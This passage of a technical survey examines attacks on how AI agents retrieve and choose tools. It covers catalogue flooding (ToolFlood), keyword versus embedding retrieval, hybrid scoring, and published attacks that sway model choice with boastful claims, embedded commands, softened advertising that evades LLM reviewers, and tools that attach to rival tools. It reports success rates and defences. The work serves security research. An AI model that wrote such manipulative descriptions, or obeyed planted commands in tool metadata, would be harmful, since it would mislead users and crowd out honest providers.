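An attack that publishes more tools should win more often, so the fairest comparison holds the number constant. On ToolBench, Jawad and Brunel compared ToolFlood with their own adaptation of PoisonedRAG, which writes each tool for one request:

| Tools added | ToolFlood: lists filled | ToolFlood: chosen | PoisonedRAG: lists filled | PoisonedRAG: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 64% | 15% | 54% |
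| 10 | 61% | 81% | 38% | 67% |
| 15 | 71% | 86% | 54% | 85% |
| 25 | 81% | 93% | 72% | 88% |

ToolFlood keeps honest tools off the list more often whatever the number of attack tools, but with 15 or more, its tools are chosen only slightly more often. It compares similarly with attacks designed for the selection stage. In the library of 199 tools, with ten attack tools and GPT-4o choosing, ToolFlood's tools were chosen for 77.2% of requests and those of an attack called AMA for 76.6%. ToolFlood filled 76.0% of the lists, and AMA filled 45.4%. On those figures, a seller who wants calls would have little reason to prefer ToolFlood, but someone who wants to keep a competitor's tool off the list would have good reason to.

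The results for small budgets are inconsistent. With 30 attack tools on ToolBench, attack tools fill 84–88% of short lists in one comparison, but an average of 41% in a breakdown by task, ranging from 16% for financial questions to 72% for air quality. The share of requests they win varies less, at 90–93% in the comparison and an average of 79% in the breakdown. The evidence is therefore stronger that a small flood of tools can steer an agent than that it can hide every honest tool.

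### Doorway pages for agents

ToolFlood resembles the doorway pages of early web search. In both cases, one owner publishes many entries, each written for a group of similar queries, and could send every visitor to the same service. The tools in the experiment did nothing, but a real seller could connect all 145 names to one working product.

A person can scroll past doorway pages in search results, but an agent sees only a short list of retrieved tools. If crafted tools fill that list, the agent can't see the rest of the catalogue for that search. The model can choose none of the listed tools, but it rarely does. GPT-4o called no tool for 7% of requests during the attack, compared with 2% before it.

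Jawad and Brunel tried six defences against 100 attack tools, again with GPT-4o and a short list of five:

| Defence | Attack tool chosen | Short lists filled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Filter for hidden commands | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| BM25 combined with embeddings | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Re-ranking for variety | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Adding a reputation score | 68.8% | 56.2% |
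| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0.0% |

The filter looked for commands, and the descriptions contained none. Removing near-duplicates did little because the greedy search had already picked tools that differ from one another. Re-ranking for variety starts with the most relevant tool, which was nearly always an attack tool, and then favours tools unlike those already picked. It brought legitimate tools back onto many lists, usually below the attacker's highest-ranked tool.

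The reputation test gave every honest tool a perfect score of 1 and every attack tool 0.3. With the test's weights, an attack tool needed a cosine similarity 0.30 higher than an honest rival's to rank above it. Many attack tools had that lead. A real registry could hardly give every honest newcomer a perfect score.

The per-publisher limit worked best, but all the attack tools in that test came from one account. The attacker could hold only two of the five places, and the agent picked an attack tool 41.4% of the time, about what a random choice would give. An attacker with three accounts could fill all five places again.

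Generating the text of a flood also takes little money or time. For one benchmark, the language model and embeddings cost about 25 cents, and the remaining computation took ten minutes on a laptop chip. Publishing the tools is harder. Jawad and Brunel name the official MCP Registry among the open catalogues where an attacker could publish them, but that registry describes only servers, so a flood there would have to consist of server entries. If a developer installed one server with 145 crafted tools, however, the whole flood would enter the agent's own catalogue at once. A limit per publisher would be most useful in that catalogue, since the agent's software knows which server each tool came from.

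## Whether embedding retrieval is as exposed as keyword retrieval

Most of the attacks on tool retrieval described so far targeted embeddings. ToolHijacker's comparison of retrievers, for example, covered four embedding models and no keyword retriever. The scoring rules suggest that keyword and embedding retrieval are vulnerable to different kinds of text, so they don't support the conclusion that going back to BM25 would be safer.

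### What each score rewards

BM25 scores a tool description only on the words it shares with a request. The four requests in the ToolFlood example are about rain, an umbrella, wind and sailing. A tool described as "Weather forecast for any place and date" could help with all of them, but it scores zero because it shares no useful word with any of them. Its seller would have to guess the words "rain", "umbrella", "windy" and "sail" and put them in the description. With embedding retrieval, the seller only has to know that people will ask about the weather.

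Keyword retrieval is the easier target for a seller who wants traffic from unrelated topics. In a catalogue where descriptions average ten words, such a seller could write a description of 100 keywords, one for each of 100 unrelated kinds of request. With the BM25 settings used earlier, the length correction cuts the factor for each word from 1.00 to 0.21, so the tool keeps about a fifth of the usual score on all 100 topics. For each request, it still ranks above every tool whose description lacks the keyword, though below honest tools that include it.

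Under embedding retrieval, the same list would almost never reach a shortlist, because its cosine similarity to each of 100 unrelated requests is only about 0.1.

### One description at the centre of many requests

Within a single topic, geometry favours the seller. Suppose there are *n* requests, each a vector of length 1, and every pair has a cosine of *s*. The best single description points along their sum. The sum's dot product with each request is 1 + (n − 1)s, and its length is √(n × (1 + (n − 1)s)). Dividing the first by the second gives:

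cos(centre, request) = √((1 + (n − 1) × s) / n)

For four requests with *s* = 0.8, this is √(3.4 / 4), or 0.92. If the catalogue also contains four specialist tools, each matching one request perfectly, then each specialist has a cosine of 1.00 with its own request and 0.80 with the other three. The generic tool scores 0.92 on all four, so it ranks second on every request when all the specialists are present, and first on any request whose specialist is missing.

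A cosine similarity of 0.8 is high for real requests. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model built on a language model to measure the similarity of short texts on the same topic. Pairs of texts ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 for modern architecture and from 0.32 to 0.82 for comedy films. The requests in the ToolFlood experiments were even less similar, with averages between 0.31 and 0.52.

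The formula also gives the centre's average cosine when only the average similarity between requests is known. The third column of the table is calculated this way from figures that Jawad and Brunel published for 50 test requests per task. The last column shows how often 30 attack tools filled the whole short list.

| Requests about | Average cosine between requests | Centre's average cosine with them | Nearest honest tool | Short lists filled |
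|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Text messages | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Music | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 48% |
| Checking email addresses | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Finance | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 16% |

In all ten tasks, a single point at the centre would on average be closer to the requests than the nearest honest tool. The difference is largest for air quality, where the flood worked best, and almost disappears for finance, where it worked worst. Across the other eight tasks, the difference is only loosely related to how well the flood worked. A real description may also miss the centre, since a seller can choose only the words and the model determines their position. Still, these numbers help explain how such a small number of tools could take over a topic, since honest descriptions leave its centre empty.

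### Hubs

Some texts, called hubs, lie close to many others without anyone planning it. Hubs among tools can be found by counting how many requests have each tool among their *k* nearest. With 1,000 requests, 200 tools and *k* = 5, the average count is 25. In collections of vectors with many dimensions, the counts are often very uneven, with a few items appearing in hundreds of nearest-neighbor lists and many in none.

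This happens because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, most unrelated texts have nearly the same cosine with a given request. A text near the average of the whole collection is slightly closer than usual to everything, which is enough to rank it above the others for many requests. A vague description such as "Helps with everyday questions" might become a hub by accident, while the generic weather tool above is a deliberate one. The nearest equivalent under BM25 is a page containing a whole dictionary, but BM25's length correction penalises that page heavily, whereas cosine similarity has no such penalty for general text.

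### The same attacks on both kinds of retrieval

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, ran the closest thing to a direct comparison, using product listings and queries from Amazon. In their system, BM25 or an embedding model finds ten products, a language model reorders them, and the same model reads the top five and recommends three. The researchers picked the product in sixth or tenth place after reordering, added attack text to its listing and ran the whole search again. They tried seven attacks from earlier papers. These are the results for products that started in tenth place:

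| Added text | Still in top ten, BM25 | Still in top ten, embeddings | Recommended, BM25 | Recommended, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying advice that repeats the query (CORE-reason) | 91.0% | 98.5% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| Imitation customer review (CORE-review) | 89.5% | 95.0% | 46.5% | 47.0% |
| Sales claims and commands, revised by a language model (TAP) | 89.5% | 87.0% | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| Fixed instruction to the ranking model | 50.5% | 68.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
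| Gradient-optimised strings, average of three attacks | 72.8% | 77.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Every product was in the top ten before the attack, so the first two columns mostly measure how much the added text hurt retrieval. This limits what they show about attacks on retrievers. The attack texts were written to sway the language model, and most of them hurt retrieval slightly more with BM25 than with the embedding model.

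The columns also come from different queries, because Yin and colleagues sampled 200 for each retriever. Only 55 queries were in both samples, and they used those to compare the retrievers directly across 14 combinations of attack and starting place. Only CORE-reason showed a consistent difference. With embeddings, the product it promoted ranked about 2.2 places higher and reached the final five about 20 percentage points more often.

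Pooling all 14 tests gives a one-sided p-value of 0.003 for the hypothesis that attacks work better against embeddings. Yin and colleagues attribute this result almost entirely to CORE-reason. The evidence is probably weaker than the pooled p-value indicates, because the standard pooling method assumes independent tests and these reuse the same 55 queries. CORE-reason's lowest individual p-value, 0.005, would not pass a strict correction for running 14 tests.

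The finding about CORE-reason is still plausible. Its text repeats the shopper's query several times, and BM25 limits how much repetition can raise a score and penalizes the extra length. An embedding model does neither explicitly. The result counts slightly against the idea that keyword stuffing is a problem only for keyword search.

Wang and Yu (2025), by contrast, conclude in *DeRAG* that embeddings are more robust than BM25. They attacked BM25 and an embedding model with the same program, which starts with random strings of up to five tokens, recombines them and keeps those that move a chosen wrong document closer to the top. Against BM25, the document reached the top ten for 81–99% of queries, depending on the collection. Against the embedding model, it did so for 52–100%, but for at most 57% on three of the four collections.

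But they added the string to the query, which a tool seller doesn't write. This makes BM25 look more vulnerable than it would be in a tool catalogue. An attacker who can edit the query only has to copy two or three rare words from the target document, and BM25 has no length penalty for queries. A seller has to guess the user's words in advance, and each wrong guess lengthens the description, which BM25 penalizes. The test was also small, with 1,000 documents and 100 queries per collection, and the encoder was a basic BERT model. On one collection, five random tokens brought the wrong document into the top ten for 76% of queries.

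### Fluent text and optimised strings

An attack on embeddings would matter less if it worked only on the model it was built for. Whether it also works on other models depends a great deal on the kind of text.

Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *VerTox*, trained small language models to write false documents that outrank the best genuine one. The model sees a query and the current top document, and writes a replacement. A program then scores the replacement with a single embedding model, the surrogate. If *s* is the surrogate's score for a document, the main part of the reward depends on:

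margin = (s(fake) − s(genuine)) / (1 − s(genuine))

If a genuine document scores 0.80 and a fake scores 0.90, the fake has closed half the gap to a perfect score, so its margin is 0.5. The reward also rises when the fake contradicts the genuine document, and falls when it copies the query or differs too much in length. After training on 3,000 examples, the best model needed about a second per document.

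The researchers then added one fake per query to eight test collections and used rankers that had not been used in training. The table shows how often the fake ranked first, averaged over the collections, for the best trained model and for a larger model given only instructions.

| Ranker | Type | Trained 2B model | Prompted 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Commercial embedding model | 89% | 66% |
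| RepLLaMA | Embeddings from a large language model | 84% | 55% |
| BGE-base | Embeddings from a smaller model | 82% | 54% |
| SPLADE | Learned sparse retrieval | 85% | 62% |
| RankLLaMA | Cross-encoder | 68% | 49% |

SPLADE is the closest of these to keyword retrieval. It represents a text as a list of weighted words, but a neural network sets the weights and can add words that the text doesn't contain, such as "rain" for a text about precipitation. BM25 can't add words, and Huang and colleagues did not test it.

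The prompted model's results are perhaps more worrying than the trained model's, because a seller with no technical skill could ask a chatbot to rewrite a rival's description and, on these figures, the rewrite would often outrank the original. The attack failed more often when the genuine document answered the query directly and briefly, which left little room for improvement. A short, exact tool description may therefore offer some protection against imitation.

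Strings optimised with gradients hardly carry over. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked eight embedding models, six of them built on large language models. They used HotFlip to generate 50 documents of 50 tokens each, one for each group of similar training queries, and added them to collections of millions of documents. The table gives the share of new queries for which at least one of the 50 reached the top 20 results when the attacker had full access to the model.

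| Embedding model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Embedding retrievers vary in how exposed they are. Contriever, a frequent target in attack papers, is by far the most vulnerable, partly because it ranks by dot product, which multiplies the cosine by the lengths of the vectors. A text with a cosine of 0.5 and a vector of length 2 then beats a text with a cosine of 0.9 and length 1. An attacker can raise a document's score on many queries at once by making its vector longer, and ranking by cosine similarity removes that option.

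Li and colleagues added strings optimised for one model to another model's collection, and the strings succeeded on fewer than 1% of queries for every pair of models. The comparison with VerTox is uneven, because VerTox writes a document for each known query, while Li and colleagues tested 50 documents on queries the attacker hadn't seen. Even so, the gap between under 1% and VerTox's over 80% is large enough to matter. Optimised strings probably exploit quirks of one model, whereas fluent, relevant-looking text has qualities that all good rankers are trained to reward. Replacing the embedding model would therefore do little to stop such text.

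In the same experiments, models whose document vectors were crowded together were easier to attack on MS MARCO (correlation 0.91), which hints at a role for hubs. That correlation rests on seven models, and Li and colleagues highlight the link for only one of the three collections. They also trained a small model to spread its vectors out, which lowered the average cosine between them from 0.80 to 0.14, but its results became no steadier when users reworded their queries. They report no poisoning test of that model, so it is unclear whether spreading vectors out would reduce successful attacks.

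Embedding models depend on exact words more than descriptions of them suggest. On MS MARCO's short queries, replacing one word with a synonym cut the models' ranking quality by 22–27%. A seller who puts the user's likely words into a tool description can therefore expect some gain in ranking under both keyword and embedding retrieval.

### From documents to tool search

Nearly all of this evidence concerns documents. Tool descriptions are much shorter, so one added sentence makes up a larger share of the text. In BM25, the sentence therefore incurs a larger length penalty, and in an embedding, it has more influence over the vector. Tool requests are also more repetitive than web searches, so a seller can more easily guess their words or topics.

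Embedding retrieval looks at least as exposed as BM25 to a well-written description that covers a whole topic, but less exposed to a list of unrelated keywords. The claim that embedding retrieval is more exposed overall rests on one attack in one product-search experiment, which is too little evidence.

Research has concentrated on embeddings, but some of the tool search that developers use works without them. Of Anthropic's two built-in variants, one uses BM25 and the other uses regular expressions, which are search patterns. The pattern "rain|forecast", for example, finds every text that contains either word. With regular expressions, a provider could add hundreds of words to a description to match more searches, and the extra length wouldn't count against it unless the software corrects for length when it orders the matches. The embedding attacks on tools from the previous section are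 little evidence of how exposed either variant is. A ToolFlood description might do well under BM25 if it happens to contain the right words, but the attack wasn't designed for that.

The choice between keyword and embedding retrieval also affects how well honest tools are found. Li and colleagues estimated the ranking quality of BM25, a keyword method, at 30.4 out of 100 and that of Qwen3, an embedding model, at 49.1, averaged over 11 kinds of retrieval task. Giving up embeddings for safety would therefore make rankings of general documents much worse. For agent skills the loss may be small, since plain BM25 did about as well as the alternatives in the SkillSeek experiments.

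### Whether a hybrid score makes the seller win twice

Hybrid retrieval combines a keyword score with an embedding score. Depending on how the engineer combines them, a tool with a crafted description may need to score well on both or on only one.

The crudest method takes the top few tools from each list and passes them all on. If a tool with a crafted description has a 50% chance of making each list, and the chances are independent, it has a 75% chance of being passed on. Requiring a place on both lists would cut that to 25%, but would also exclude honestly described tools whose wording differs from the user's.

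Most hybrids add the scores in some way. One method is to add the raw numbers. Another first divides each BM25 score by the highest one, so that both scores run from 0 to 1. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the tool's position in each list:

RRF(d) = the sum, over both lists, of 1 / (60 + the rank of d in that list)

The constant 60 is conventional and keeps first place from counting too much. A tool missing from a list gets no score from that list.

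The table applies all three to "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" and the weather tools from earlier, including the stuffed version of `sky_helper`. That version's 40 words are mostly city names, so suppose its toy vector is now (1, 1, 8, 0), which has a cosine of 0.49 with the question.

| Tool | BM25 | Cosine | Raw sum | Scaled sum | Rank fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `city_forecast` | 5.28 | 0.89 | 6.17 | 1.48 | **0.0323** |
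| `rain_radar` | 7.26 | 0.75 | 8.01 | **1.56** | 0.0320 |
| `sky_helper`, stuffed | 8.87 | 0.49 | **9.36** | 1.49 | 0.0318 |
| `meteo_daily` | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.0161 |
| `get_weather` | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.0156 |

Each method puts a different tool first. When the raw scores are added, BM25's larger numbers outweigh the cosine, so the seller only needs to manipulate the keyword score. Rank fusion does best here, moving the keyword-stuffed tool from first to third and the right tool to the top.

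But only a place on the list matters at the retrieval stage. With a short list of three, every hybrid method includes `sky_helper`, which ranked last by cosine, and leaves out `meteo_daily`, an honest tool that shares no word with the question. Embedding retrieval alone would have included `meteo_daily` and left out `sky_helper`.

Rank fusion is stricter in a large catalogue. Suppose each list stops at 60 tools. A tool ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.0164, while a tool ranked last in both scores 2/120, or 0.0167. Any tool on both lists therefore outranks any tool on only one. A seller who has prepared for just one kind of retrieval gets a tool into the results only if the two lists share fewer than *k* tools.

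A seller can usually prepare for both kinds of retrieval at once, because a fluent sentence about the right topic that also contains the user's likely words scores well on either, as CORE-reason did. Consistent with this, in the one hybrid test on tools, adding BM25 to the embedding score barely reduced ToolFlood's success. The language model that wrote those tools had seen sample requests, so its descriptions probably included many of the words that users choose. Jawad and Brunel also had a language model paraphrase each request, without the hybrid defence, and the attack's success rate barely changed, from 84.6% to 85.2%. They didn't test BM25 alone, so the hybrid result doesn't show whether BM25 ranked the attack's tools low but was outweighed by the embedding score, or ranked them high too.

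A hybrid doesn't reliably find better skills either. Yang and colleagues tested one that combined BM25 and embeddings by reciprocal rank fusion and let the agent rewrite its own searches. It beat plain BM25 in one of four settings, with a single run in each. Developers would have more reason to adopt a hybrid if tests showed that it resists attack. Such a test would have attackers write tool descriptions for BM25, embeddings and a hybrid separately, with the same requests and the same number of tools each time. It would also include an honest, clearly described new tool for comparison.

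## How wording sways the model's choice among tools

The retrieval stage scores each description more or less independently. At the selection stage, the language model reads the whole short list before it chooses a tool, a step that classical ranking lacks. The model's choice can depend on how a description compares with the others, on the order of the list, and on sentences unrelated to what the tool does.

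The nearest equivalent in web search to a model choosing among tools comes after the ranking, when a person reads ten titles and snippets and clicks on one. A title that overstates what the page offers can attract that click, but the searcher finds out within seconds. An agent gets no such warning when a tool returns a plausible wrong answer.

The provider of `sky_helper` could influence this choice through persuasion, by describing the tool as the most trusted weather service, or through instruction, by telling the model to use it for every weather question. The provider could also leave the description alone and change the tool's name, or try to get it listed first. Many of the published attacks combine these methods, so their headline figures don't show which one caused the effect.

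### Uneven choices without an attacker

Models choose unevenly even among descriptions that nobody has tuned for them. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models sets of five tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They used ten sets with 100 requests each, and ran every request five times so that each tool came first once. They measured bias as the distance from an even split among the *K* tools:

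δ = ½ × the sum, over all K tools, of |P_i − 1/K|

*P_i* is the share of choices that go to tool *i*. If one of five tools gets 60% and the others get 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to other tools to make the split even. The maximum δ for five tools is 0.8, when one tool gets every choice.

On average, δ ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same formula applied to list positions gave 0.17 for Qwen3 235B and 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2. When one kind of bias was high, the other was usually low, and position mattered most in sets where the model had no clear favourite. Five of the seven models largely shared the same favourites, so a description that does well with one of them will probably do well with the others. An even split is a fair standard only if the five tools are equally good. The researchers checked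 that the tools could do the job, but not how well they did it.

The best predictor of a tool's share of selections was how close its description was in meaning to the request, but this left more than 60% of the variation unexplained. Descriptions mattered more than names. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each set, about a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices changed. Even after they replaced all names and descriptions with random characters, the choices stayed uneven.

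Familiarity from training may be part of the reason. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on 3.5 million tokens about one tool, and the tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% an even split would give it.

Promotional wording had little consistent influence on these choices, which seems to contradict the rest of this section. But the study included only 50 tools, and if few of their descriptions used much promotional wording, its effect would be hard to detect. Experiments that add such wording to an existing description are better evidence.

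### Praise and commands

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from a public test of tool use, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. They ran each pair in both orders because position alone strongly affected the choice. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second.

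The table shows the edited tool's usage divided by the original's. A ratio of 1 means the edit made no difference.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to call the tool whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claims that the tool is the most effective for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Makes that claim and gives that instruction | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claims active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
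| Adds an example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Mentions a famous company or person | 1.1–1.4 | about 1.0 |
| Claims many users or GitHub stars | 1.1–1.3 | about 1.0 |
| Makes the description longer | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Changes the tone to professional or casual | 1.1 | about 1.0 |
| Adds a translation | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Combines six of these edits | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The first three rows test a persuasive claim and an instruction, separately and together. On both models, the claim alone worked better than the instruction alone, and combining them worked better than either. Some of the weaker results on GPT-4.1 understate its preference, or at least make it less clear, because the model could call both tools. For example, when the edit named Google as the developer, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 66.7% of cases and the original in 46.5%.

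The combined edit's more than tenfold advantage applies only to these two models, on which Faghih and colleagues had selected the edits. Across ten models and a larger set of requests, the combined edit led the original by 56.3% to 18.3%, or about three to one. The single sentence with the claim and the instruction led by 81.8% to 7.3%, or about eleven to one. On o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, that sentence won 87.2% to 0.0%, while the combined edit won 45.4% to 37.8%, so adding more claims to an effective one can apparently weaken it.

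The models also responded differently to other kinds of wording. Claiming that a tool was actively maintained worked far better on OpenAI's models than on the others, while usage examples worked better on the open models. On o4-mini, naming OpenAI as a satisfied user gave a tool a lead of 76.0% to 8.8%. A seller who knows which model most customers use can therefore tailor a tool's description to that model, as web publishers once wrote different doorway pages for different search engines.

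### Praise with no command and no facts

A model could read the claim that a tool is the most effective for a purpose as information about the tool. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) removed most of that ambiguity by using a program to check that the praise contained no numbers or words about capabilities. Wang also fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. In each trial, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini, both small OpenAI models, had to call one of two tools. The tools appeared in both orders. The table gives the change in the edited tool's share of calls, in percentage points.

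| Added text | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity with developers | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of happy users | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| A fact that someone could check, such as a forecast's resolution | +28 | +40 |

One superlative phrase did about as well as a checkable fact. This is discouraging for an honest seller, because anyone can write a superlative without doing the work of finding out and publishing a forecast's resolution.

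The effect of the full set of praise held up when Wang ran the locked analysis once on three kinds of application he had kept aside, at +35 points for nano and +31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a significant effect there, but those tests were too small to detect effects below 16 to 26 points. He calls his findings provisional until two raters have checked the phrases without knowing the results.

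He had earlier run exploratory tests on five models, using longer sales copy that also mentioned capabilities. All five favoured the tool with the sales copy. DeepSeek-V3 chose it 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 68% of the time, where an even split would be 50%. Claude did not respond to any single kind of praise.

### Names and places in the list

Position influenced the choice of tool more than praise did in Wang's main experiment. When two listings were identical, the first led by 72 points on both models. Praise could overcome this lead on nano, which picked a praised tool in second place 98% of the time, compared with 76% for a plain tool in first place. On mini, the two rates were about equal. In the exploratory tests, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral tools only 21% of the time.

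Providers do not usually control the order in which an agent's software lists tools. But if the software sorts them by retrieval score, a description written to score well can also move the tool up the list, and a model that favours the top of the list is then more likely to choose it.

The evidence on tool names is mixed. *BiasBusters* found that scrambling them had a small and erratic effect. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) put the word "best" in front of a tool's name, and in most tests the model then picked that tool every time. GPT-4o was the exception, and sometimes picked the renamed tool less often than chance. The rival tools all had the same name, so the renamed one stood out more than it would in a real catalogue.

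### Tuning a description from usage figures

A seller can also test different wordings on agents and keep the one they choose most often. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automates this. The attacker is an ordinary provider who can see rival tools, a sample of user requests and how often agents call each tool. A language model proposes a new name and description, and the attacker measures the selection rate over 100 requests, then gives the model the result along with all earlier attempts. After up to ten rounds, the attacker keeps the version with the highest rate. Online shops do much the same when they test two versions of a page on their visitors.

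The experiment had ten tasks with five competing tools each, so an even split would give each tool 20% of the choices. The researchers attacked every tool in turn and shuffled the list. For comparison, they took the original description and added one fixed set of sentences based on the most successful edits by Faghih and colleagues.

| Model | No change | ToolTweak | Fixed boastful suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
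| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The fixed suffix did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, although it required no feedback or computation. ToolTweak's rates are slightly inflated because each is the best of up to ten rounds. If a tool's true rate stayed at 20% and each request were an independent draw, the best of ten rounds of 100 requests would average about 26%. This effect is small compared with DeepSeek's 81.6%, but it could explain much of the gain on Llama.

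ToolTweak does have an advantage that selection rates don't capture. Its text has to stay realistic, and a reviewer may accept a well-written description but reject one that ends in four boasts. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. An attacker who saw neither the rivals nor any requests still reached about 60%, compared with about 80% for one who saw both. Descriptions tuned on one model also worked on others, and the model choosing the tool mattered more than the model that wrote the description. Agents running DeepSeek picked the attacker's tool about 60% of the time, whichever model wrote its description, while those running Gemini or Llama mostly picked it 20–40% of the time.

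Tools with long, complicated parameter lists gained less from changes in wording. A seller can advertise such a tool well and still not have it chosen, because the model has trouble filling in the parameters.

### Quieter advertising

*MPMA* tested how far a seller can tone down the boasting. Wang and colleagues used eight kinds of MCP server, including weather, time and web search. In each, the attacker's server competed with five others that had the same function, so an even split would give it 16.7% of the selections. When its description began with one added sentence claiming world-beating quality, five models picked it in almost 100% of cases.

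They then had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions in four advertising styles and repeatedly soften the wording, keeping the versions that looked least suspicious. The average selection rates were 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79% on DeepSeek-V3, 74% on Qwen3, 63% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22% on GPT-4o. Descriptions that imitated expert advice were selected most often, at least 95% of the time on every model except GPT-4o. Each combination of model, server and style was tested with only ten requests, and many results were 0% or 100%, so the averages are more reliable than the individual results.

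When other language models judged the descriptions, they flagged 37.5% of those with the single boastful sentence. They flagged at most 5% of the softened ones, a lower rate than the 10% for untouched descriptions.

One small test had the opposite result. Wang and colleagues offered DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini eight time servers, six of them with manipulated names or descriptions, and each model picked a plain one every time. The models' replies gave its simplicity as the reason, though that may not be the real cause. Because the test covered only one kind of server, it is only a hint that plain text can stand out among boastful descriptions.

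### Persuasion against instruction

A direct comparison of persuasion and instruction comes from Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, whose method appeared earlier as AMA in the tests of ToolFlood. Like ToolTweak, it generates descriptions with a language model and measures how often an agent picks them. The difference is in which versions it keeps. A version that agents pick with probability *p*, written as a revision of a parent with probability *p*₀, gets the value:

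V = p + λ × (p − p₀)

The second term rewards recent improvement, so the search keeps working on text that is still getting better. With λ = 0.5, a version that has risen from 40% to 60% scores 0.70, slightly more than the 0.695 for one that has risen from 65% to 68%.

Mo and colleagues simulated agents in ten lines of work, such as managing investments. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with a plain command to use the attacker's tool, with an attractive description but no command, and with both together.

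| Model | Command | Description, field known | Description, field unknown | Both, field known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 96% | 83% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 95% | 77% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92% | 95% | 39% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 81% | 23% | 98% |

Persuasive descriptions beat the command on the three open models when the attacker knew the agent's field and its usual tools. Without that knowledge, they did much worse on Qwen and GPT-4o-mini. A seller of weather tools knows what customers want, so the higher figures apply to ordinary tool spam. Optimisation added less than one might expect, because asking a language model for attractive descriptions already reached 72–90% when the attacker knew the field.

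Commands to use a tool are easier to filter out in principle, but a filter would also catch some honest sellers' tools. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that the descriptions of some popular, harmless tools contain emphatic orders to use them.

### Matching the words of the request

A seller can also make the description fit the request better, without using praise or commands. In *BiasBusters*, a close match between the two was the best predictor of a tool being picked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, turned this into an attack on agents' choice of skills. They expand the skill's description with phrases that recur in people's requests, followed by technical features that the skill supports and its rivals rarely mention, such as linking a summary to the exact passages it cites.

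The full attack also needs a prepared prompt, which the attacker publishes on a prompt-sharing site and the user copies. The prompt asks for those same details in everyday words, so the attacker's skill looks like the best match. With seven skills to choose from, eight models chose the attacker's skill 63.5% of the time on average, up from 15.2%. Seven human reviewers would have blocked 2.9% of these texts, compared with 91.4% of those containing an open command.

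Most sellers can't get users to copy a prompt, so the result for the description alone is more relevant to them. When users wrote their own requests, the added phrases raised the rate from 15.4% to 27.4%. The gain is modest, and some of it may be deserved, since a description that names more of a skill's real functions is a better one.

Newer and larger models were generally easier to steer with the full attack. The selection rate, averaged over the four task types, rose by 30 points on the Llama models, 53 on the Qwen models and 68 on GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Better language comprehension also makes a model more sensitive to the planted details, so improving it is unlikely to stop this attack.

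### Tools that attach themselves to a rival

In the attacks described so far, tools compete to be the one the agent picks, but an agent often calls several tools for one job. In *Les Dissonances* (NDSS security symposium, 2026), Li, Cui and colleagues used this to attack popular tools without competing with them. The attacker describes their tool as preparing a popular tool's input or checking its output, and the agent then calls both.

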